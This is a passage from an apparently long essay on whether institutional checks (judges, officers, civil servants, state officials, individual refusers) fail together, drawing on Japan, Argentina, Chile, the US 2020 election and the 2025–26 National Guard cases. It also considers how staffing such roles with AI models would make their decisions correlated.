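|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the armed forces or US bases were unconstitutional | 47 | 5 | Less time in prestigious posts |
| Electoral districts that favoured rural voters, before the mid-1980s | 89 | 7 | More time in branch offices |
| Injunctions against the national government, 1961–70 | 130 | 42 | Less time in prestigious posts |

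The numbers are small, and the results in the first and third rows pass the usual threshold for statistical significance only because Ramseyer and Rasmusen tested for harm alone, not for harm or benefit. The electoral cases are more persuasive because the party changed its strategy. While the LDP depended on rural seats, judges who struck down the districts suffered in their careers. After its leaders decided to court city voters instead, judges who struck down the districts suffered no measurable harm. A personnel office that just disliked bold judges would have punished both groups. Judges also suffered no measurable harm for issuing injunctions against local governments, many of which the LDP no longer controlled.

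John Haley, an American expert on Japanese law, holds instead that politicians long ignored the courts and that the judges who ran them worked hard to protect their autonomy. The two views can be reconciled, because politicians who trust the judges in charge rarely need to intervene. A judge with a disappointing career would struggle to prove the reason, since, as Ramseyer and Rasmusen observe elsewhere, the administration could always blame poor judgment or bad luck.

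Most promotions rewarded good work. *Judicial Independence in Civil Law Regimes* (1997), Rasmusen and Ramseyer's study of 275 judges, found strong evidence that the system favoured the brightest and most productive. *Why is the Japanese Conviction Rate so High?* (2001), by Ramseyer and Rasmusen, found that judges' careers suffered when they acquitted defendants on statutory or constitutional grounds, often in politically sensitive cases, but not when they decided that prosecutors had charged the wrong person.

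Judges seem to have learned from what happened to their colleagues. Published district court rulings that granted preliminary injunctions fell to 20 in the 1970s and to 17 between 1981 and 1997. Ramseyer and Rasmusen have defended "managed judges", arguing that career incentives make the law predictable, so people need fewer lawyers, and that the political harm is trivial because few cases involve politics. Taxpayers and litigants may benefit, but those few cases are the ones that matter for a check on power.

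### Argentine judges and falling governments

Judges with insecure jobs sometimes rule against the government for the sake of their careers. Argentina's constitution gave Supreme Court justices life tenure, but new governments kept replacing them. The generals who took power in 1976 installed an entirely new court, and so did the elected government of Raúl Alfonsín in 1983. Carlos Menem enlarged the court from five justices to nine in 1990, which helped him appoint six of them. Justices lasted 5.6 years on average, compared with 16.3 in the United States.

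In such a country the next government is a bigger danger to a judge than the present one, which appointed the judge. Helmke (2002), in *The Logic of Strategic Defection*, predicted that justices would start ruling against a government once it looked likely to fall. She examined 7,562 votes by Argentine justices from 1976 to 1995. Up to 1980, 36% of votes went against the military government. In 1982 and 1983, as it weakened, the figures were 48% and 46%. Under Alfonsín the share rose from about 37% to 47% in his last two years. Under Menem it fell to about 25% near the end of his first term, when he was popular and heading for re-election.

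The change was sharpest in cases about prisoners the military had detained or made to disappear. None of the 11 votes in these cases went against the government in 1981, but 69% of 39 votes did in 1982. Similar cases had been reaching the court since the coup, so it is hard to argue that the government had only just begun to break the law. New appointments don't explain the shift either, because the four justices who served both before and during the military's decline also changed how they voted. Helmke accepts that judges may also have been following public opinion. Votes against Alfonsín's government did not rise as she expected in cases that the government itself had appealed.

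Helmke suggests that legislators, officials and central bankers with insecure jobs may behave in the same way. If they do, the strength of the ruler becomes a common cause that makes all these checks fail together and later revive together. Suppose a ruler is strong half the time and weak the other half, and that each of five checks fails with probability 0.55 against a strong ruler and 0.05 against a weak one. Each check still fails 30% of the time overall, as in the earlier arithmetic, but all five fail with probability

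0.5 × 0.55^5 + 0.5 × 0.05^5 ≈ 0.025

That is about ten times the figure for fully independent checks. Nearly all of the risk falls when the ruler is strong and the public most needs protection. The courts, the legislature and the civil service could recruit and train their staff entirely separately and still fail together if everyone in them is watching the same opinion polls.

### Staff without a career

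An AI model has no promotion or pension at stake, nobody can punish it with a posting to Miyazaki, and it has no reason to soften its rulings to please the next government. Replacing officials with AI would therefore remove much of the pressure that Ramseyer and Rasmusen found in Japan, along with the opportunism that Helmke found in Argentina. It would also remove useful incentives. Officials with long careers ahead of them are less willing to risk those careers for a bribe, and officials who don't depend on a minister can gain by exposing the minister's friends. Officials also have what Madison called "personal motives" to defend their institution's powers. Developers can instruct a model to defend a court's powers, but the model has no personal stake in keeping them.

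A bench of human judges usually includes people whom different governments chose over several decades. Using one model in every courtroom is more like having a single government appoint the whole bench on the same day. If the tax office and the police use that model too, all three institutions have staff with the same training. A model is also easier to replace than a bench of judges. Argentina's rulers had to force out judges or enlarge the court, and everyone could see them do it. A ministry could change models through a routine contract or a software update that few people notice.

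Some of the career pressure shifts to the supplier, because a government can offer it contracts, cancel them or threaten it with new regulations. In Japan each judge had to decide whether to risk a career by ruling against the government, and some did. A supplier might make a single decision for all the courts it serves. It might also be harder to intimidate than a young judge, particularly if it earns most of its money abroad and would lose other customers by giving in. A supplier that expected the government to fall could turn against it, as Helmke's judges did, and the change would affect all its public customers at once.

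The people still heading each institution would have careers that the ruler could influence. A chief judge or an army chief would choose the model, set its instructions and perhaps approve its decisions. In Japan the LDP needed both a friendly Supreme Court and a system of promotions to influence more than 2,000 lower-court judges. If a model did the lower courts' work, controlling the people at the top might be enough. But if those people had secure posts and came from separate backgrounds, concentrating authority in them would hinder the ruler, who could no longer get round a stubborn chief judge by putting pressure on her juniors. Elected legislators would be affected least, as long as voters still chose people to fill the seats.

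Most of today's heads began in junior posts. If AI systems take over those posts, the Secretariat will have few experienced judges to promote, and armies and ministries will also struggle to fill their senior ranks. England could still appoint judges from private practice, as long as law firms kept training young lawyers. Elsewhere, a ruler would have a respectable excuse to bring in outsiders and could choose them for loyalty.

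## Professional duties that differ between judges, soldiers, officials and journalists

The Japanese judges who ruled against the LDP damaged their careers, and some of them probably expected to. People accept such damage partly because of what they believe their job requires. The duties that come with a profession or office are called role morality, and they may differ from everyday morality. A defence lawyer must keep a murderer's secrets, for example, and a judge must free a prisoner she believes is guilty if the evidence is too weak. Since these duties differ between professions, people in each profession face a different question when given an abusive order.

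### Arguments about role morality

In 1973 a client told two lawyers in New York State, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, where he had hidden the bodies of two teenagers he had murdered. They confirmed his story and kept it secret for months, even when the victims' parents asked Armani for help. Much of the public was outraged, but most of the legal profession supported them.

Luban and Wendel (2017), in *Philosophical Legal Ethics*, trace the modern debate about such conduct to the 1970s, when the Vietnam War and the civil rights movement had made many Americans suspicious of institutions. In his 1988 book *Lawyers and Justice*, David Luban defended role morality on the condition that every step in its justification holds. The lawyers' silence is justified if their duty of confidentiality requires it, the duty if defence lawyers need it to do their job, and the job if criminal trials need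 defence lawyers. The trials must in turn do enough good to justify the rest. Another argument, which Wendel attributes to the legal scholar Monroe Freedman, is that lawyers can protect individuals only if they are independent from the state.

Applbaum, in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), begins his case against role morality with Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Louis XVI appointed Sanson, who later executed the king and then members of each political faction that lost power in the Revolution. Applbaum examines defences based on consent, fair play, good outcomes and legitimate authority, and concludes that a role can rarely make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. Sanson was a skilled professional but did not check anyone's power. Ethics Unwrapped's *Canceling Lawyers and Role Morality* gives a recent example of the same danger in the lawyers who filed frivolous lawsuits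 to support Donald Trump's false claims about the 2020 election.

Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, compares three accounts of what a role does. On the balancing account, a role adds some reasons to the others a person must weigh. On the shielding account, it replaces ordinary morality with a separate code. Russell prefers the filtering account, on which a role excludes some reasons but leaves others in force.

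Russell's main example is Linda Keen, Canada's nuclear safety regulator. In 2007 her commission kept a reactor closed because its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency power. The reactor produced isotopes for medical scans and cancer treatment, and hospitals began to run short. Ministers pressed Keen to reopen it. She replied that the law let her consider only nuclear safety, and that Parliament could weigh the shortage. Parliament voted unanimously to restart the reactor, and the government soon removed her from her post. He thinks Keen was right to refuse even if Parliament was also right to overrule her.

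The choice between these accounts affects whether checks fail together. If judges, officers and regulators each weighed everything, they would be answering the same question, and one convincing lie about an emergency could mislead them all. Filtering gives each a narrower question. It also forced the Canadian government to make its case openly in Parliament.

### Four professions

| Profession | Central duty | An order it gives reason to resist | An abuse it can excuse |
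|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Decide by law and evidence | Convict an opponent without proof | Enforcing an unjust law |
| Army officer | Obey lawful civilian authority and stay out of politics | Help one party keep power | Standing by while police arrest the opposition |
| Civil servant | Serve any lawful government impartially | Refuse pensions to opposition voters | Running a cruel policy efficiently |
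| Journalist | Publish the truth and protect sources | Drop a story or name an informant | Hiding a powerful source's role |

In the classic account of the officer's duty, *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington wanted governments to leave military matters to professional officers, who would in return serve any legitimate civilian government. Peter Feaver, in *Armed Servants* (2003), doubted that professionalism was enough. He compared officers to employees, who are more likely to stall when they dislike an order and don't expect punishment. Neither account settles what an officer should do when civilian authorities conflict, as the president and the National Assembly did in Seoul. Jeong, the counterintelligence officer, took that question to lawyers, so his resistance depended partly on another profession.

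Max Weber argued in 1919 that a civil servant who disagrees with an order should object and then carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed. He also observed that a bureaucracy will work for whoever gains control of it. Bernardo Zacka's *When the State Meets the Street* (2017) shows how much discretion officials still have. Zacka worked at an anti-poverty agency in the United States and found that front-line staff tended to become indifferent, strict enforcers or devoted carers. If both were told to cut off a group of claimants, an enforcer might look for grounds to do it, while a carer might look for exceptions.

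Journalists may have to defy a court as well as a government. In 2005 Judith Miller of *The New York Times* spent 85 days in jail for refusing to name a source to a grand jury. Her source was the vice-president's chief of staff, so her silence protected a powerful official.

Suppose a president announces that the opposition is planning a coup and orders its leaders' arrest. Soldiers can't check the intelligence and may have only minutes to act, so an order from their commander might persuade them. That order gives a judge no reason to approve the detention, because a judge has to ask what law permits it and what evidence supports it. A reporter has to find out whether the plot exists. The president therefore needs a separate argument for each profession, and a lie that persuades soldiers may fail when a judge or reporter examines it.

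### An experiment with judges, lawyers and the public

These differences matter only if professional training changes how people decide. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues tested this on 1,554 Americans in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016). They used four questions about equality and the role of government to place each person on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian.

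Everyone then had to imagine being a judge and rule on two ambiguous laws. In one case, the defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve, and participants had to decide whether this counted as depositing "junk" or "debris". Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers helping migrants who crossed the border illegally, and the rest read that the defendants were building a border fence. In the other case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre without knowing that a law forbade it. The centre supported abortion rights in one version and opposed abortion in the other. Neither the defendants' purpose nor the centre's position on abortion had any bearing on the legal questions.

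They had a large effect on the public. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% ruled against the aid workers but only 41% against the fence builders. Among egalitarian communitarians the figures were 52% and 74%. The table combines both cases and shows how much likelier people were to find a violation when that result suited their worldview:

| Group | People | Effect of worldview (percentage points) | 95% margin |
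|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 800 | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 284 | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 217 | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | 253 | −5 | ±12 |

The figures for judges and lawyers are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most judges and most lawyers also cleared the defendants in the water case and ruled against the police officer. Kahan and colleagues attribute this to what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense", a trained ability to notice which features of a case matter, much as a chess player recognises a strong position. The students' result is too uncertain to show much alone, but it fits the idea that this ability starts to develop in law school and grows with practice.

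The experiment can't rule out a small bias. The judges' results were 20 times as likely if worldview had no effect as if it had a ten-point effect, but only 2.7 times as likely as if it had a five-point effect. The judges were also volunteers from state courts deciding invented cases, with no government pressing them and no promotion at stake.

Legal training did not protect against partisanship outside legal reasoning. The same judges and lawyers split along cultural lines over the dangers of climate change and legal marijuana, as the public did. A judge who has to decide whether protesters endanger the country may therefore be as partisan as anyone else. An earlier experiment by Redding and Reppucci found that judges' politics influenced their rulings on whether the death penalty was constitutional. Kahan and colleagues don't regard this as bias, because that question requires a moral judgement,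 but many disputes about emergency powers also require one.

Shared training makes it harder to divide judges by appealing to party or culture, but it can also spread a doctrine that favours the ruler, as with the law professors described earlier.

### Chile's apolitical judges

General Augusto Pinochet and other commanders overthrew Chile's elected socialist president, Salvador Allende, in September 1973. They closed Congress, banned parties and purged the civil service, but left the courts alone. Hilbink (2007) asked in *Judges Beyond Politics in Democracy and Dictatorship* why judges who had made their careers under democracy then supported a dictatorship.

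According to Hilbink, human rights lawyers filed more than 5,400 habeas corpus petitions between 1973 and 1983, and the courts rejected all but ten. Habeas corpus requires the authorities to bring a prisoner before a judge and justify the detention. The Supreme Court complained that the petitions distracted it from urgent business. It also gave up its power to review the decisions of military tribunals. In a petition quoted by the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, relatives of 62 missing people said that almost all the information in the court files came from the families' own efforts.

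Hilbink studied 35 years of published rulings on civil and political rights and interviewed judges and lawyers. Fear of Pinochet can't fully explain why the courts failed to protect these rights, because they had failed to do so long before the coup and continued to fail after civilian rule returned in 1990. Class interest also explains little, since almost 80% of the people whose backgrounds she recorded came from lower-middle-class or middle-class families. Personal politics mattered more. A powerful group on the Supreme Court sympathised with the military, although Allende and his reforming predecessor, Eduardo Frei, had appointed most of the justices.

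Many Chilean lawyers blamed the courts' failure to check Pinochet on legal positivism, which judges had learned as a duty to apply the text of the law whatever the result. Yet the courts had looked beyond the text when Frei and Allende used existing legal powers to challenge private property. Judges saw those rulings as neutral and professional, but they called it "political" to defend the left or criticise Pinochet. The Supreme Court controlled promotions, so its definition of "political" spread through the judiciary. Doing nothing was always safe for judges because nobody regarded it as political.

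Some Chilean judges took the risk, including one who investigated the disappearance of 12 Communist Party members and charged current and former officers. The Supreme Court dismissed the case under an amnesty law, and when he refused to stop, his superiors suspended him for insubordination, as the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Crime and Impunity in Chile* recounts. Argentina's junta replaced up to 80% of judges after its 1976 coup, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Chile judiciary shut its eyes to junta's brutality, report says*. Pinochet did not need to do the same, and Chile's courts failed as a check even though they kept most of their formal independence from him. In its *Public Declaration on the 40th Anniversary of the Fall of the Democracy* (2013), Chile's national association of judges apologised to the victims and said that the judiciary "could and should have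 done much more".

Keen and the Chilean judges both held that political questions were for others to decide. This restraint obstructed the ministers, who needed Keen's approval to run the reactor, but helped Pinochet's government, which already held its prisoners. Staying out of politics tends to protect people when the ruler needs a professional's co-operation, but not when the victims need it. An officer who follows this norm may refuse to clear a parliament but may also refuse to protect it from the police.

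Judges, officers and civil servants all learn some version of this norm, so it could cause all three to fail together. A ruler who persuades them that a purge is purely political gives them a respectable reason to stand aside. Journalists are less likely to accept that reason, because reporting on politics is part of their job. A norm is much harder to use as an excuse when it requires a specific action, such as a judge making the government produce a prisoner, than when it only requires neutrality.

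### Giving an AI model a professional role

An office can assign an AI model the role of judge in its prompt, the instructions it receives before a task. Kahan and colleagues gave much the same instruction to 800 members of the public, who still ruled according to their worldviews. Unlike them, a model has usually been trained on a large amount of law, but naming a role seems to add little to that training. In *Playing Pretend* (2025), Basil and colleagues gave six models difficult exam questions, including some on law, and told them they were experts in the subject. With one exception, this made no significant difference to their accuracy.

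Eric Posner and Shivam Saran came closer to testing a judge's duty in *Judge AI* (2025). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, a war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to American federal judges. The judges were more lenient when the defendant seemed sympathetic, and precedent had little effect on them. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked. In this experiment, the model's training had more influence than the role in its prompt.

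A judge who applied the law as literally as GPT-4o might have granted more of the Chilean petitions, since the regime often broke the country's own legal codes. But that judge would probably also have obeyed Pinochet once he changed the law.

How firmly a model keeps to a role may also depend on the conversation. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues measured activity inside three models and found that they stayed close to their usual assistant character during coding tasks but drifted from it when users were emotionally distressed or pressed them about their own nature. Officials who wanted an AI judge to approve a detention might be able to draw it out of its role in similar ways, though none of these three studies tested that.

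Human professionals learn their duties over years of practice, among colleagues whose respect they could lose. Developers can train a model on professional conduct, which shapes its behavior more deeply than a prompt does, but the model has no colleagues whose respect it could lose. Developers could use four prompts to give the same model the duties of a judge, an officer, a civil servant and a journalist, but an argument that overcame its training could work in all four roles. Training a model on a profession's past work could also pass on that profession's failings. A model trained on Chilean judgments from the early 1970s might treat protecting dissidents as a political matter rather than a legal one, while still treating the protection of property as law.

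## Local officials and local loyalties

Chile's Supreme Court controlled judges' careers throughout the country, so its idea of what counted as political affected every court. In a federal country, where the constitution divides power between a national government and states or provinces, many officials are outside the control of any such central body. Governors in Oregon and Texas do the same job but answer to different voters, so a president who has won over one state's officials still has to win over the other's. Governors also live among the people their decisions affect and control staff and records that the national government needs.

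### Madison's count of soldiers

In January 1788 Madison argued in *Federalist No. 46* that Americans would feel closer to their state governments than to the national one, because the states would hand out more jobs, manage more of daily life and employ more of people's friends and relatives. If the national government did something unpopular in one state, residents could refuse to work with its officers and the state legislature could put legal obstacles in the way. Madison expected an attack on the powers of all the states to unite them, so that their influence on one another would spread resistance rather than surrender.

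He then imagined the national government building an army to use against the people. He estimated that it could raise at most 30,000 soldiers, who would face a militia of nearly half a million, about 17 men to each soldier, under officers the states had appointed. The federal force is now the larger one, with about 1.3 million troops on active duty compared with about 430,000 in the National Guard, which grew out of the militia. The president can also call the Guard into federal service. Madison was more accurate about jobs, since state and local governments still employ several times as many civilians as the federal government.

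### The right to withhold staff

The federal government may not order state officials to carry out its programmes. This anti-commandeering rule took its present form in the Supreme Court's *Printz v. United States* (1997). A 1993 law had required the chief law enforcement officer in each area to run background checks on handgun buyers until a national system was ready. Two of these officers, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, sued and won five to four. The majority reasoned that federal power would grow immeasurably if Washington could use the police of 50 states at no cost to itself. It also worried that Congress could weaken the president by having thousands of local officers he did not control enforce its laws.

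The rule protects a refusal whether or not the federal policy is abusive. It still lets the federal government send its own officers or attach conditions to the money it gives states. Teaching American History's *Printz v. United States* gives the example of Congress getting states to raise the drinking age to 21 by threatening to withhold some of their transport funds.

Bulman-Pozen and Gerken (2009), in *Uncooperative Federalism*, argue that state officials can often resist federal policy better by helping to run federal programmes than by staying out of them. Washington depends on these officials, increasingly so as they gain expertise. The legal scholar Larry Kramer, whom they quote, observed that Congress cannot "fire" the states and have federal staff take over. State officials also learn through regular contact how the system works and whom to ring. French mayors, for instance, have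 less formal autonomy than American ones but more influence, partly because they constantly deal with central ministries. State officials also have their own voters, who may dislike the federal policy and back them against it.

Some states have used these advantages to design welfare programmes that undermined the federal policy they were meant to carry out, and some have refused to enforce parts of the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law of 2001, that they considered unconstitutional. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken conclude that courts should let Congress commandeer state officials, because officials who carry out federal policy reluctantly can dissent effectively. That is plausible for a welfare rule that takes years to put into practice, but unlikely to hold when officials are ordered to detain people next week and would break a legal duty to help if they delayed.

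### Georgia, 2020

Joe Biden beat President Trump in Georgia in November 2020 by about 12,000 votes out of five million. Counties run elections in the state, and the secretary of state, then the Republican Brad Raffensperger, certifies the totals. County staff counted the ballots again by hand, and Biden was still ahead. Raffensperger certified the result on 20 November, although both of Georgia's US senators, also Republicans, had demanded his resignation. A machine recount at Trump's request changed little. In December Trump pressed the Republican governor, Brian Kemp, to summon the legislature to appoint different electors, and Kemp refused.

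On 2 January 2021 Trump spoke to Raffensperger by telephone for about an hour. Trump asked him to "find 11,780 votes", one more than Biden's final margin, and suggested that Raffensperger might be committing a crime. Raffensperger replied that the president's data was wrong. When Trump's lawyers asked for voter records, Raffensperger's lawyer said that the law did not allow the office to share some of them. *The Washington Post* published a recording of the call the next day.

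Trump could not dismiss Raffensperger or Kemp, because Georgia's voters had elected them, but he could dismiss Byung J. Pak, the federal prosecutor in Atlanta, who had found no evidence of the fraud Trump alleged. Pak resigned on 4 January after hearing that Trump wanted to fire him. Holding elected office made it possible for Raffensperger and Kemp to refuse Trump, but it doesn't explain why they did, since many other elected Republicans in Georgia answered to the same voters and wanted the result changed. Even after defying Trump, both men had enough support in Georgia to win their 2022 Republican primaries against challengers he had endorsed.

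Reversing Georgia's result alone would not have been enough for Trump. Biden had 306 electoral votes and needed 270. He would have kept at least 270 if any two of the disputed states had been reversed, but would have lost his majority if any three of the five largest (Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin) had been. If officials in each of the five give in with probability 0.05 and decide independently, the probability that at least three states give in is 0.0012. If instead a common cause makes all five give in together with probability 0.04, and each state's overall probability stays at 0.05, the probability that at least three give in is 0.04, about 35 times as high. Independence matters more here than in the earlier table because each check is more reliable; in that table, where each check failed 30% of the time, a common cause made almost no difference to the chances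 of a ruler who had to defeat three out of five.

The officials' position weakened afterwards. In 2021 Georgia's legislature removed Raffensperger as chair of the State Election Board and gave the board power to take over county election offices. In January 2026 FBI agents with a search warrant took the 2020 ballots from Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta. Local custody of records can delay central government and force it to give reasons to a judge, but may do no more.

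### The National Guard, 2025–26

Governors normally command the National Guard in their states and mostly use it after natural disasters, as States United's *Backgrounder* explains. A federal statute lets the president take command during an invasion or a rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute the laws. In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, Trump used the statute to take command of 2,000 members of California's Guard, and then 2,000 more. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, objected. According to Fortune (2025), no president had deployed a state's Guard without its governor's permission since 1965.

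California sued the day after the troops arrived, and a federal judge ruled for the state three days later, according to a later order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). The appeals court suspended the ruling within hours, before it took effect. A week later, three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously extended the suspension while the appeal went ahead (*Newsom v. Trump*, 2025), and the troops stayed.

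The next case was in Portland, Oregon, where Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee, blocked the president on 4 October from using 200 members of Oregon's Guard. The administration turned to 200 California Guard members already under federal command and to troops from Texas. Immergut then barred it from sending Guard troops to Portland from anywhere in the country, according to Smart Cities Dive. In *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025), a divided Ninth Circuit panel backed the president on the Oregon troops, but the court agreed to rehear the matter. After a three-day trial, Immergut made her ban permanent, though she said she was not ruling out every future deployment, according to OPB's *Federal judge permanently blocks Trump from deploying National Guard to Portland* (2025).

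In Illinois, Trump called up 300 of the state's Guard on 4 October and sent Texas Guard troops to Chicago the next day. Some troops reached an immigration facility in the suburb of Broadview before a judge stopped the deployment. The case decided the matter nationally in December, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) that "regular forces", in the provision Trump had used, probably means the military and not civilian agents. Another law usually bars the military from law enforcement, so the president could probably call up the Guard under this provision only where he could lawfully use the army and the army was not enough. The vote was six to three, and Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that Illinois had abandoned this argument in the lower courts and that the Supreme Court had revived it unasked.

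On 31 December Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from all three cities. "We will come back," he wrote, "perhaps in a much different and stronger form" (Price and Ding, 2026, *Trump backs down on sending National Guard into Chicago, LA and Portland*). The Oregon case ended in February 2026, when the Ninth Circuit (2026) let the administration drop its appeals, leaving Immergut's ban in place. The court would not let the government drop the California appeal, according to Moore (2026) in *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat*. On 23 October 2026 a divided panel ruled that the Los Angeles deployment was probably illegal too. The troops had left long before, but Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, thinks the decision is important because it limits how far judges must defer to a president who declares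 an emergency.

The governors resisted mostly in court, because they had lost command of the troops. No Guard unit is known to have refused to go. IBTimes UK's *Supreme Court Weighs In for First Time on Trump Military Use* reported that retired military leaders filed a brief supporting Illinois and warned against politicising the armed forces. In Los Angeles, the troops were on the streets for months while judges disagreed.

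Party mattered as much as territory. California, Oregon and Illinois had Democratic governors. Newswav reported that Republican governors agreed to deployments in Memphis and New Orleans and kept command of the troops. A governor from the president's party may be no check at all, even if she lives far away. The Supreme Court's ruling also left presidents other ways to deploy troops. Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted that it did not address the Insurrection Act, which lets presidents use troops at home in some emergencies, and that it might lead presidents to send the regular army instead.

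### Troops from somewhere else

Rulers who doubt local forces usually bring in others. Soldiers from another region have no relatives in the crowd, won't run into the people they hurt afterward, and may not share their accent or language. They know little about the dispute except what their officers tell them. When Chinese troops first tried to enter Beijing in May 1989, residents surrounded their trucks and argued with them, and the advance stalled. Two weeks later the leadership sent in a larger force, with units from several parts of the country, which shot its way to Tiananmen Square.

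Imperial China's rule of avoidance barred magistrates from serving in their home province, because the court feared they would favour their families. The rule probably reduced favouritism, but it also meant that an official who received a harsh order owed nothing to the people who would suffer from it.

Sending Texas troops to Chicago fits the pattern, but judges intervened before anyone could see whether Texans would have behaved differently from Illinoisans. Using outsiders normally requires someone else's co-operation, and the governor of Texas, a Republican, agreed. The use of Californians in Oregon was different, because a president who has lawfully taken over one state's troops may not need any governor's consent to move them to another state.

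### When local power protected the abuse

Lyndon Johnson was the last president before Trump to call up a state's National Guard over its governor's objections. He used Alabama's in 1965 to protect civil rights marchers. In 1957, the governor of Arkansas had used his Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of that Guard and sent in paratroopers from Kentucky. Hot Air's *Newsom Loses Bigly To Trump In the Ninth On Nat'l Guard* (2025) cites Little Rock to argue that a president need not wait for a full rebellion. But Eisenhower relied on the laws now known as the Insurrection Act, and Trump used a different statute.

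Sheriffs, school boards, judges and voter registrars across the South were largely independent of Washington, and they used that independence to maintain segregation. They were not independent of one another, because nearly all were white and answered to electorates that excluded most Black citizens. A Black family that the sheriff had wronged would usually get no help from the judge or the legislature either. In Mississippi, applicants to vote had to interpret a passage of the state constitution, and the registrar chose the passage. About 7% of Black adults there were registered in 1964. Under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the federal government sent examiners to register people, and by 1967 the figure was about 60%. The examiners were useful because they lacked local ties, which is also why outsiders are useful to a tyrant.

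Local refusal has also worked against racial oppression. Before the Civil War, several Northern states forbade their officials to help catch people who had escaped from slavery. Congress responded in 1850 by giving the job to federal commissioners. Local independence blocks good and bad central policies alike, so its value depends on which government is committing the abuse.

### Systems without a home town

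An AI system that a national government runs centrally has no local ties in Portland or any other city, and the government can change its instructions everywhere at once. A single system could also have treated people applying to register to vote in Mississippi more fairly if it had asked everyone the same questions, but segregationists in charge of it could have excluded Black voters in every state.

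AI that can do state officials' work threatens the states' bargaining power even if every official keeps her job. Kramer argued that Congress could not fire the states because it had nobody to replace them. A federal agency whose AI systems could assess welfare claims in all 50 states would have a replacement. Under *Printz*, state officials could still refuse to help, but their refusal would hinder the federal government much less.

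The states would keep some leverage because they hold driving licence records and voter rolls, and cities run most of the police. If a state stores this data on its own machines and controls the model that uses it, the federal government has to ask for access, pay for it or go to court. A state that rents its system is more exposed, because *Printz* protects state officials but not their suppliers. A president who can't order a state to change how it decides claims might pressure the company whose system decides them. Many states also buy technology through NASPO ValuePoint, a programme in which one state leads contract negotiations and others join the contract. This saves money, but if dozens of states choose the same model, their decisions will hardly be independent of one another. They could avoid this by buying from several suppliers.

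The federal government has tried to limit how states regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have restricted state AI regulation. In December Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. The order also called for a bill that would override such laws but leave alone the states' own buying and use of AI. Congress can override many state laws that regulate private companies, but under *Printz* it probably could not order a state to hand its welfare decisions to a federal AI system, though it could offer money to states that agreed.

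## Individual conscience and refusal

Under *Printz*, a state can refuse to lend its officials to the federal government. An individual official or soldier who objects to an order has less protection and often has to decide alone, with little time and a superior watching. But when an abuse needs many people, many people have a chance to refuse on grounds of conscience.

### Fifty people and fifty copies

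Suppose an abuse needs 50 people, and each would refuse with probability 0.05. If they decide independently, all 50 comply with probability 0.95^50 ≈ 0.08, so the probability that someone refuses is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

Suppose 50 copies of one AI model do the same work, and the model also refuses such an order with probability 0.05. The copies have the same training, so if they all receive the same order, they either all comply or all refuse, and the probability that any of them refuses is still 0.05. To match the 50 people, the model would need to refuse with probability 0.92.

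This comparison assumes that the ruler needs all 50 and can't replace anyone who refuses. Often he can. If he has ten more people in reserve who would refuse at the same rate, he fails only when at least 11 of the 60 refuse:

| Probability that refusal stops the ruler | 50 people deciding independently | 50 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| He can replace nobody | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| He has ten more people, or ten more copies | 0.0002 | 0.05 |

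The model does better in the second row because the ten extra copies refuse along with the first 50. The ruler would have to find a different model or go back to using people.

The figure of 0.92 also depends on people deciding independently. If the ruler's cover story convinces everybody half the time, and each person refuses with probability 0.10 the other half, the average refusal rate is still 0.05, but the probability that someone refuses falls to about 0.50. Copies of a model may also behave differently from one another, since their output is usually partly random. That randomness would be a poor safeguard, because the ruler can easily repeat the request. A copy that refuses at random one time in 20 would refuse three requests in a row only one time in 8,000.

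### Reserve Police Battalion 101

On 13 July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp told nearly 500 German policemen, mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg, that they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed what followed in *Ordinary Men* (1992), using the postwar interrogations of 210 members of the battalion. One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp cut the captain off, and ten or twelve others then stepped forward.

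Less than 3% of the battalion opted out before the shooting began. More men asked to be let off once it started, or slipped away, and Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the firing squads avoided killing or stopped. The battalion still shot between 1,300 and 1,500 people that day. In a group of 500, somebody was almost bound to refuse, but Trapp had enough other men to carry out the killings.

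Fear of punishment explains little of the obedience at Józefów. Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann said beforehand that he would not take part in shooting defenceless women and children, and was given a different assignment. Browning adds that no defence lawyer in the postwar trials documented a case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. He puts more weight on conformity. A man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and looked weak in front of them. Daniel Goldhagen used much of the same evidence in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) to argue that the men killed willingly, out of an antisemitism peculiar to German culture. On either account, their decisions were far from independent, because the men shared a prejudice, a group they wanted to belong to, or both.

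### Milgram's rebels

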